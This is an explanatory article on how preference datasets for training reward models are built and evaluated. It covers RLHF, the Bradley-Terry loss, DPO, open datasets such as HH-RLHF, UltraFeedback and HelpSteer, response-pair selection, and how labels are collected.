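# Preference datasets for reward models: how they are built and tested, and how they go out of date

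## What preference data is and how a reward model learns from it

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts (the questions and instructions people give a language model), each with two or more responses and a record of which response a judge found better. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number that predicts human judgement of the response. They then use that number to train the language model that the public will use. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

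The method predates today's chatbots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) contains its main parts. In 2022 OpenAI applied it to its language model GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

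*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which describes a preference dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, states that older public datasets "need to be updated to remain effective" as language models grow stronger. The reason depends on what a reward model can and cannot learn from its data.

### Why people compare responses

A program can check some answers, for example by comparing a sum with the known result, running code against tests, or confirming that a reply contains no capital letters when the prompt forbids them. Even these checks can miss errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that automatic marking of mathematics usually ignores the intermediate steps, and that tests for code are always incomplete.

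Most requests have no correct answer to check a response against. When contractors sorted the prompts behind InstructGPT's comparisons by type, about 57% were open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18% were classification or question answering. One sample prompt asks for a short story in which a bear befriends a seal at the beach, and nobody has a formula for measuring the quality of that story.

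Developers usually begin by paying people to write good answers for the model to imitate. But telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook on RLHF, gives this as a main reason why learning from preferences works. Comparing two answers is also easier than scoring each one out of five. Two people who disagree about which poems deserve a four may still agree on which of two poems is better.

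### The steps of RLHF

To build InstructGPT, OpenAI first had about 40 contractors write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them on some 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting model that could follow instructions passably.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking shows which response the contractor preferred in every pair, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. OpenAI trained the reward model on these comparisons.

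In the last step, the starting model became the policy, the usual term for the language model being trained. It wrote responses to about 31,000 further prompts, which had no labels. The reward model scored each response, and a learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The policy does not chase the score alone. Training subtracts a penalty for straying from the starting point, so that the quantity it maximises, on average over prompts x and responses y, is

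r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the response, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If β is 0.05 and the policy is now 10,000 times more likely than the starting model to write a certain response, the logarithm is about 9.2 and the penalty is about 0.46. The change is worthwhile only if the response scores at least 0.46 above the alternatives. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while real quality falls.

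Developers can repeat the last two steps by collecting new comparisons of outputs from the best current policy, training a new reward model, and training the policy again. The 2019 work also retrained its reward model periodically on fresh samples. However, most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models at the imitation stage, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO.

### One preference pair

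The smallest unit of the data is a preference pair: one prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, of a course that accompanies the textbook, gives a miniature example about the French capital. With the question written out, the record looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | What is the capital of France? |
| Response A | Paris. |
| Response B | Paris – the capital since 987, home of the Eiffel Tower. |
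| Label | B is better than A |

In the training file, B becomes the chosen response and A the rejected one, even though A answers the question well. B adds a date that a historian might dispute, since the French court sat at Versailles for most of the century before the Revolution. The label records only that a judge liked B more than A. Lambert stresses that "chosen" means better than the alternatives shown, and that a comparison can be useful even if every response is right or every one is wrong. For example, a judge who picks the less mistaken of two bad proofs still provides information about what makes a proof better.

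The pair has three parts: the prompt, the responses and the label. Any of them can go out of date while the others remain valid. The prompt becomes outdated if users stop asking for capitals and start asking for working software. The responses become outdated if no current model would write anything like A, because the contrast between A and B then never comes up again in training. The label becomes outdated if judges who once rewarded extra detail come to prefer a one-word reply. Relabeling the old responses would fix only the outdated label.

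### From comparisons to scores

A reward model must give a number to a single response, but its training data contains only verdicts on pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the link. It assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of one item beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. A neural network can output any number, positive or negative, so Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, writes each strength as the exponential of a score. For two responses A and B to a prompt x, the formula becomes

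P(A beats B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [ exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B)) ] = 1 / [ 1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))) ]

The probability that one response is preferred over the other depends only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 0 gives each response a 50% chance. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Each extra point multiplies its odds by about 2.7.

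Training then looks for scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual verdict:

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected | x) = log[ 1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)) ]

| Score gap between A and B | Chance that a judge prefers A | Loss if the judge chose A | Loss if the judge chose B |
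|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is high when the reward model confidently prefers the wrong response, but a confident correct preference reduces the loss only slightly more than a moderate one. The size of the correction from each pair equals the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong verdict. This probability is 50% when the two scores are equal and only 5% when the chosen response already scores three points higher. The model therefore learns very little from pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin.

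When judges disagree, the score gap reflects how divided they are. If 73 judges in 100 prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, and a wider gap increases it. The gap does not directly measure how strongly each judge felt. For Llama 2, Meta added that information by using annotators' ratings of how strong their preferences were, with a loss that required a wider gap for stronger preferences. Meta dropped this method in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

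The formula assumes that people's preferences can be represented by one score per response. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by 1, so A scores 2 higher than C and should beat it 88% of the time. Real judges don't have to follow this pattern. Lambert notes that preferences shift with context and framing, and that over complex choices they can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that worked in early RLHF and remained in use.

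To build a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model, add a layer that outputs one number, and read that number at the end of the response. They also have to be careful how they group the comparisons for training. Ouyang and colleagues found that if they shuffled all comparisons together, the reward model overfitted (learned its training examples too closely to do well on new ones) after a single pass through the data, because each response appeared in as many as eight comparisons. They prevented this by putting all comparisons from one prompt in the same training step.

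### Why scores compare only within a prompt

Suppose a reward model gives the two Paris answers scores of 1 and 2. Now add 50 to the score of every response to that prompt. The scores become 51 and 52, the gap is still 1, the predicted preference is still 73%, and the loss has not moved. The same holds if the added amount differs from prompt to prompt. For any function f of the prompt alone,

[r(x, A) + f(x)] − [r(x, B) + f(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

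The preference data therefore fit r and r + f equally well, so the judges' verdicts do not determine which one training produces. As Wang and colleagues point out, a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. (This ambiguity does not arise for a reward model that learns to predict ratings on a fixed scale.) There is also no particular score at which a response becomes good. OpenAI chose a zero point for InstructGPT by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0.

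In theory the shift does no harm to the policy. For any one prompt, the policy chooses only among responses to that prompt, and the shift raises them all equally. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the exact solution of the penalised training problem:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Wang and colleagues still consider the offsets a practical difficulty, because the training loss does not account for how they differ between prompts.

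The problem is clearer when someone ranks responses across prompts. Lambert gives an example in which a developer has five prompts, with four scored responses to each, and wants to select five responses for further training. Choosing the best response to each prompt covers all five prompts, while choosing the five highest scores overall selects two responses to one prompt and none to another. Lambert warns that the second method favours easy prompts. With a Bradley-Terry reward model, it may also favour prompts whose offset happens to be high.

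### Putting the scores to use

The simplest check on a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which it scores the chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy depends only on the order of the two scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3. Disagreement among people also limits how high accuracy can go. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on data from four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% on the preferences of labelers who had supplied training data and 69.6% on those of the group left out. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another.

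The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, in which a developer generates N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This does not change the language model. Because all N responses answer the same prompt, the unknown offset does not affect which one scores highest. A developer can also train the language model to imitate the highest-scoring responses, a technique known as rejection sampling.

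Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Chen and colleagues derive it by turning the exact solution above around, so that it expresses the score through the policy:

r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) would be hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the score gap just as f(x) did. Putting what remains into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss in terms of the policy's own probabilities:

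loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(chosen | x) / π₀(chosen | x) ) − log( π(rejected | x) / π₀(rejected | x) ) ] )

where σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), the same curve that turned gaps into percentages. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. If β is 0.1 and training has tripled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the implied score gap is about 0.18, which corresponds to a 54% chance of preference.

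In this basic form of DPO, the policy learns directly from the responses in the dataset, and nothing scores the new responses it writes during training. It therefore matters a good deal which model wrote the dataset's responses. Preference data is on-policy if its responses come from the model being trained or a close relative, and off-policy if they come from other models. Lambert notes that the wider field of reinforcement learning uses "on-policy" only for data from the latest version of the policy, while work on preference data accepts data from the current family of models.

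In offline RLHF, the developer works from a fixed dataset, while in online RLHF, the current policy keeps supplying new responses for judgement during training. A fixed dataset can be on-policy when it is collected and off-policy a year later because the policy has changed.

### What makes a dataset useful

A dataset is useful for best-of-N, where a reward model picks the best of several responses, roughly to the extent that it yields an accurate reward model. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. The same language model wrote all the responses. The reward models' accuracy on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks, where 1 would be a perfect match.

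The results were different when the same team used each of 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, starting from an open model that averaged 54.1 across nine tests. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought it to about the same level, near the 60.3 that a comparable DPO model reached. But the gains were much smaller when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those used to train the policy. This was true even of some reward models that scored among the highest on the benchmark. A likely reason for the difference is that best-of-16 only selects from what the language model already writes, while PPO keeps changing what it writes.

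Shang and colleagues found a still weaker link between a reward model's accuracy and the policy's real improvement. They trained four language models of one to three billion parameters with 13 reward models each, and used another reward model as a substitute for true human judgement. The correlation was below 0.4, even after they adjusted accuracy to ignore harmless errors, and in some settings it was negative.

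Their theory suggests that this happens because wrong scores for responses the policy hardly ever writes have almost no effect, and some errors even help. In a small simulation, the best response had a true value of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. With correct scores, the policy first came to favor the mediocre response, which it was more likely to write at the start, and kept favoring it for a long time. When the researchers wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, the policy learned to favor the best one without this delay. The proof covers a much simplified policy with a single prompt, so it explains how a more accurate reward model can improve a policy less, but not how often this will happen.

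The usefulness of a preference dataset is, then, how much the reward model it yields improves the policy now being trained. In symbols, for a dataset D and a policy π,

usefulness(D, π) = quality of π after training with D's reward model − quality of π before

The same difference applies to DPO, but without the reward model. The definition includes the policy, so one dataset can have different values for two policies, or for two successive versions of the same policy. Measuring a dataset's value directly requires running the training and having people judge the results, which takes far more work than computing pairwise accuracy on stored comparisons.

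## Choosing the prompts and the responses to be compared

A developer has to find a prompt and obtain at least two responses to it before anyone can judge a pair. The choice of prompts and responses limits what the reward model can learn. If no prompt asks for code, the labels contain no information about which code people prefer. If every response comes from one weak model, the reward model does not learn to tell two good answers apart.

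### Where the prompts come from

Anthropic paid crowdworkers to write the prompts for HH-RLHF (the "HH" stands for "helpful" and "harmless"), a dataset from April 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked the workers to hold open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models and choose the more helpful response. In separate conversations, the workers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful one. Each choice influenced what came next, so the helpfulness conversations tended to get better and the harmfulness conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues believed this difference made it hard to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to have workers mostly choose the response that takes the conversation in a better direction.

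Volunteers wrote both the prompts and the replies for OpenAssistant, which appeared in April 2023. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists the dataset at 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. The messages form trees, in which one prompt branches into several replies and each reply can branch again.

A forum can supply prompts, responses and labels at once. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 sections of Reddit, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). Each comparison consists of a post and two comments on it. A comment counts as preferred if it has the higher score despite being newer, since the older comment has had longer to collect votes.

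Such data is plentiful, but training on it may make a model worse. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open language models of seven to eight billion parameters on up to 10,000 pairs from SHP, HH-RLHF or HelpSteer3, a later NVIDIA dataset. They first trained each model to imitate the chosen responses and then applied DPO. An AI judge compared the models' responses with the chosen responses in HH-RLHF's test set. All three models did worse after training on SHP than before it, while training on HelpSteer3 improved them steadily as the number of pairs grew. Training on HH-RLHF gave results in between, even though the test prompts came from that dataset.

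Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Reddit scores reflect humour and visibility as well as helpfulness, and that forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies. Limiting SHP to certain topics and filtering it by score did not close the gap. Some of the harm may have come from the imitation step, which a separate reward model would not go through. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, added SHP and two other older datasets to a reward model's training data. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 73.7% on SHP's test pairs, but only from 65.1% to 65.2% on comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project, which were not in the training data.

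Logs of real chats are now a common source of prompts. ShareGPT has about 90,000 ChatGPT conversations that users voluntarily posted up to April 2023. WildChat has a million conversations up to April 2024. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), WildChat's creators collected them by running public chatbots on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. Neither log contains preference labels, so developers take the prompts and generate new responses to them.

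Logged prompts also reflect what users expected of chatbots at the time. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took its multilingual prompts from ShareGPT and most of its other prompts from WildChat. Annotators' judgements clustered around a tie on the multilingual prompts and more often clearly favoured one response on the rest. One possible reason is that the ShareGPT prompts date from early 2023, when users expected little of chatbots in languages other than English and sent them easy requests, on which models differ less. But the annotators for the multilingual part also came from a different company, so the age of the prompts may not be the cause.

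Comparison websites collect prompts and votes together. A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one. One release from the site contains 106,000 comparisons among 55 models (*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*, 2026). A later release, Arena Human Preference 140K, covers April to July 2025.

Developers can also combine existing collections. Cui and colleagues drew the 63,967 prompts in their UltraFeedback dataset from six collections. They took 20,000 prompts from ShareGPT and 10,000 each from two sets of AI-written instructions, and added questions that test truthfulness, questions with false premises, and a range of standard language tasks. Nectar, from November 2023, also drew on several collections, including HH-RLHF and a log of a million chats from Chatbot Arena and a related site.

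### Sampling prompts from a log

A random sample of a chat log would contain many requests for the same few things. Wang and colleagues drew more than 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts from ShareGPT and balanced the selection in several steps.

The team first deleted ChatGPT's replies, leaving only the users' prompts. They removed prompts in other languages and prompts containing code, because their annotators could not judge them. Software then sorted the remaining prompts into about 1,000 topics, and the team drew equally from each. A topic that made up a tenth of all the chats would therefore supply only about a thousandth of the sample.

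Next, a language model rated the complexity of each prompt on a five-level scale. Wang and colleagues sampled the lower four levels equally and gave the highest level double weight, so the highest level makes up a third of the sample if every level has enough prompts. They did this because real requests can be complex and sometimes contain several requirements. As a result, the sample no longer reflects how often people make each kind of request.

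ShareGPT has few of the tasks that businesses want, such as summarising a document or extracting facts from it, so the HelpSteer2 team added a small number of its own prompts for these. The original HelpSteer, from 2023, consisted entirely of business tasks. About 29% of HelpSteer2's samples are conversations with several turns, in which an NVIDIA model with 22 billion parameters rewrote the assistant's earlier replies.

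HelpSteer3-Preference filled the gaps this filtering left. About 22% of its samples concern code in 14 programming languages, 20% are in 13 natural languages other than English, and 12% concern science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The conversation leading up to the judged response averages 2,638 characters, compared with 711 in the earlier version.

### How many responses, and from which models

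More responses per prompt yield more pairs but require more reading. HelpSteer had annotators rate four responses to each prompt. HelpSteer2 reduced this to two so that annotators could concentrate better. UltraFeedback used GPT-4 as its judge, so fatigue was not a concern, and it collected four responses per prompt. Four responses form six pairs, which would make 383,802 pairs across all the prompts. The dataset has 340,025, probably because the other pairs were ties.

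The responses in HH-RLHF came from one developer's models, mainly ones with 52 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues gathered them in three batches. The first came from the initial models, the second from the same kind of model with an early reward model picking the best outputs, and the third from models trained with reinforcement learning. The responses in the first HelpSteer came from a single 43-billion-parameter model.

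For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues built a pool of 17 models and picked four at random for each prompt. The pool ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. It was designed to keep writing style separate from quality. If only the best model in a dataset always wrote in bullet points and the others never did, the reward model could learn to give high scores to bullet points. They therefore included large and small models from the same families, so that the same style would appear in both good and bad responses. To vary the models' behaviour further, they also gave each one a randomly chosen instruction, such as to put honesty first.

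HelpSteer2's responses came mostly from three generations of NVIDIA's own Nemotron models:

| Source | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Nemotron-2 (43 billion parameters) | 18.9% |
| Nemotron-3 (8 and 22 billion) | 40.4% |
| Nemotron-4 (15 and 340 billion) | 26.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, from the company Mistral | 7.9% |
| Human writers | 5.9% |

The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources. Some of the models were trained only to imitate examples, while others had also gone through RLHF or DPO, which made the responses more varied. The average response was three times as long as in the first HelpSteer.

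For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used 17 models that were popular when annotation began in August 2024, ranging in size from Gemma (2 billion parameters) to Nemotron-4 (340 billion). Each prompt had responses from two different models. The dataset came out in March 2025, when the choice of models was already seven months old.

### What the licences allow

UltraFeedback's GPT-4 judgements are cheap and consistent, but a company may not be free to train on them. Wang and colleagues explain that the terms of several model providers forbid using a model's output to develop competing models. Any business that trains its own language model on UltraFeedback or Nectar therefore takes a legal risk. NVIDIA deleted ChatGPT's replies from the ShareGPT conversations for this reason. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA signed a contract with Mistral so that it could publish responses from two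 of Mistral's models.

Different parts of one dataset can have different licences. In an early Chatbot Arena release, the prompts can be used commercially but the models' responses cannot, according to *PerSPL* (2026). *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) explains that in the later releases, each provider's terms govern the responses. SHP has no formal licence, and its creators say that the text belongs to the Reddit users who wrote it.

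Open models remove much, but not all, of this difficulty. Banerjee and colleagues generated and labelled more than 100,000 pairs for each of two tasks without any proprietary model. But they based their prompts on a collection of invented personas that had a non-commercial licence, so they chose a non-commercial licence for their own data.

### The main open datasets

Human-labelled collections from 2026 compare pieces of work much longer than a chat reply. Arena Webdev Preferences, released in October with *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), contains 6,858 pairs of websites. Users of the Code Arena site asked two anonymous models to build a website and voted for the website they preferred. The researchers kept only votes from people who had spent between one and ten minutes trying out the results. The dataset also includes the steps each model took to build its site.

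*DSArena* (2026) applies the same method to data analysis. Over four months, 779 people cast 2,038 votes on work by 12 models. On average, an analysis took 12 minutes to run and produced a 13-page report. Both collections are far smaller than the chat datasets, and each comparison takes more computing and more of the voter's time.

| Dataset | Released | Size | Prompts | Responses | Judge | Licence |
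|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | About 169,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | Anthropic models, mainly 52 billion parameters | Crowdworkers | MIT |
| SHP | February 2023 | 385,000 pairs | Reddit posts | Reddit comments | Reddit votes | None |
| OpenAssistant | April 2023 | 161,443 messages | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers | Apache 2.0 |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 63,967 prompts, 255,864 responses | Six existing collections | 17 models | GPT-4 | OpenAI's terms limit commercial use |
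| HelpSteer2 | June 2024 | 10,681 pairs | Mostly ShareGPT | Nemotron models, Mixtral, human writers | Paid annotators | CC-BY-4.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 pairs | WildChat, ShareGPT | 17 models | Paid annotators, many of them specialists | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Arena Human Preference 140K | 2025 | About 140,000 pairs | Site visitors | Models on the site | Site visitors | CC-BY-4.0 for prompts, providers' terms for responses |
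| Arena Webdev Preferences | October 2026 | 6,858 pairs | Site visitors | Coding models | Site visitors | Open release |

MIT, Apache 2.0 and CC-BY-4.0 all permit commercial use.

### How far apart the two responses should be

A single label is little better than random when two responses are almost equally good. The label is reliable when one response is much worse, but the reward model may learn little from the pair. Researchers have run several experiments to find the best difference in quality between the two responses.

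Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, removed pairs whose responses had similar scores from HH-RLHF. They trained a reward model on about 120,000 pairs, used it to score both responses in each pair, and kept only the pairs with the widest score gaps. They then trained a new reward model on those pairs and used it to train a policy with PPO. They measured how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's responses to the chosen responses in the test set.

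| Starting model | All pairs | Random subset | Widest gaps | Share kept in the widest-gap subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

These are the best results from several subset sizes, which makes both the filtered and the random subsets look better, but filtering by gap beat random selection at almost every size. Part of the benefit probably came from removing wrong labels. When GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs again, it agreed with the original label on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the widest gaps, and less often where the gaps were narrower. Filtering barely changed the reward model's pairwise accuracy, even though the policies improved.

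Lin and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for preferring wide and consistent gaps. If a share p of judges would prefer the chosen response, a single label treats p as if it were 1. They calculate the resulting squared error in the loss as

error = [ variance of p + (1 − average p)² ] × average of (score gap)²

The first factor shrinks as p approaches 1 and varies less. The formula treats the two factors as independent, but in the Bradley-Terry model p depends on the gap. For a single pair, the error is (1 − p)² × gap². This is zero for an exact tie, highest at a gap of about 1.3, and small again above 3. The argument therefore supports choosing very wide gaps over moderate ones, but not discarding near-ties.

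The gap can also be too wide. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had each of four models write 200 responses to every prompt and scored them with a reward model. From each set they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, the one nearest the average, and those nearest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses can form 21 pairings, so the team used DPO to train 21 policies from each model, 84 in all. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2, which has an AI judge compare answers to 805 questions and can correct for length.

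Choosing a response two standard deviations above the average and rejecting one two below usually worked best. Trained on these pairs, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 48.2% of comparisons, about three percentage points more than with the usual method of pairing the highest with the lowest. When the rejected response was instead one standard deviation above the average, the model won only 34.6%. The highest-lowest pairs gave the lowest training loss, which suggests that they were too easy and that the model overfitted.

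Xiao and colleagues turned this into a simple method, in which the rejected response is the worst of five and the chosen response is the best of as many as the developer's budget allows. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the average, but if scores are normally distributed, it lies only about 1.2 standard deviations below on average. The method improved results in their tests, but the exact position of the rejected response may matter less than avoiding the very worst responses.

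Response pairs that work well for DPO may not work well for training a reward model. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated responses to UltraFeedback's prompts with 30 open models and compared ways of picking two for each prompt. An AI judge supplied the labels. They then used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model, which averaged 0.506 on four tests of the policy and 0.290 on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2.

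| How the pair was picked | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Two at random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Two that both seem likely to be best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Always the same large and small model | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Widest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Pairing responses from a 32-billion-parameter model with responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family requires no judge, since the larger model's response always counts as better. These pairs produced the best policy but the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety. A reward model trained only on responses from these two models can succeed by recognising which one wrote each response, which doesn't help it rank responses from other models.

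DeltaUCB did well on both measures. It predicts a score for every response, with a margin of uncertainty, and selects the two responses whose scores could plausibly be furthest apart. It can choose responses from any of the 30 models, so the pairs stay varied. With this method or a similar one, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced better DPO policies than 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match the original UltraFeedback.

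Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, explain why variety matters more as gaps widen. In best-of-N data, the best of a model's N responses becomes the chosen one, and the rejected one is either the worst or a random choice from the rest. Let F(y) be the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. In a simplified version, where the rejected response is a fresh random draw, the score gap that a reward model would learn between responses y and y′ is

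gap = N × log( F(y) / F(y′) ) + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows

If y is better than 80% of responses and y′ is better than 40%, the logarithm is about 0.69. Raising N from 2 to 16 then widens the gap by about 9.7, ignoring the remainder. A wide gap is easier to learn because small errors don't reverse the order. But with a large N, the chosen response nearly always comes from the top, so the data contains few comparisons between middling responses.

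The best N therefore depends on how many pairs a developer can collect. In a simulation, larger values of N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 did at least as well, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points. The team then ran a test with UltraFeedback prompts, using Llama 3.1 8B to generate the responses and an existing reward model, instead of people, to judge them. In this test, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. As the data grew, small values of N came to match the accuracy of large ones but never exceeded it.

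Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when they are plentiful. Whether this advice suits human judges depends on how many comparisons they need to find the best of N responses. The paper puts this at log₂ N, or 4 for 16 responses, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons. The 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would therefore require 30,720 comparisons, while the 8,192 pairs with N = 2 would require 8,192. A large N saves human effort only if people can pick the best of many responses at a glance, as they might with images.

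By the same formula, the gap between two responses grows when more of the model's other responses fall between them in quality. A developer can use this to make the reward model better at the distinctions that matter most. In a test on safety data, Pukdee and colleagues made low-scoring responses more common before selecting the best of four, and the reward model became more accurate at separating harmful responses from acceptable ones. Making high-scoring responses more common reduced its accuracy. Adding more of the highest-scoring responses also made the reward model worse on school mathematics problems, because fewer responses then lay between the correct solutions and the plausible wrong ones.

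## Collecting labels and deciding how much agreement is enough

Once a developer has prompts and pairs of responses, someone has to judge which response in each pair is better. The developer decides who judges, what they record, how many people see each pair, and what to do when they disagree. In one NVIDIA dataset, the rule for handling disagreement removed about 30% of the pairs.

### Who judges

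Crowdworkers are the easiest people to hire in large numbers, and they can judge any pair that needs careful reading but no special knowledge, though the reading takes time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult question. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked took only 9% longer. At £9 an hour, the rate paid for human labels in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), each such choice would cost about £1.05.

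Specialists are scarcer than crowdworkers, but they can judge work that crowdworkers cannot check. NVIDIA recruited more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for HelpSteer3-Preference. Judging science and mathematics required a relevant degree, judging code required work experience in software engineering, and judging other languages required fluency in them. Annotators could search the web to check facts but were not allowed to use language models, and they had to justify each choice in a sentence or two. In 2025, Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well language models acting as specialists compare with real ones, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists.

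Most developers buy these labels from a data company. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract with weekly deliveries over six weeks and a price of about $500,000 for a small order. Buyers throw away more of the early batches than of the later ones because they and the company are still working out the instructions.

A company can also collect labels from its chatbot's users by showing them two answers and asking which they prefer. These users often know their subject better than a hired annotator would, but the company cannot train or supervise them. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes estimating each user's attentiveness from their past choices and keeping only the labels of attentive users.

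### Choices, grades and ratings

The simplest label is a choice between two responses, which is all the Bradley-Terry loss requires. A graded preference also records how much better the chosen response is. Anthropic's crowdworkers used an eight-point scale for HH-RLHF, but the company reduced their answers to binary choices before training.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added graded preferences to the prompts and responses of HelpSteer2. The scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). It has no zero, so annotators could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid. The team wanted annotators to commit to a preference and look for small differences. But when two responses are equally good, a forced choice between them is close to random.

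With ratings, the annotator scores each response separately. Ratings can show that both responses are good or both are bad, which a comparison cannot, but they are coarser. The HelpSteer2 annotators first rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then compared the two. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, they still consistently preferred one response.

Wang and colleagues used these labels to train the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways, and measured its accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2:

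| Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choice only | 91.5% |
| Graded preference, with a wider gap required for stronger preferences | 91.5% |
| Graded preference, with more weight on stronger preferences | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

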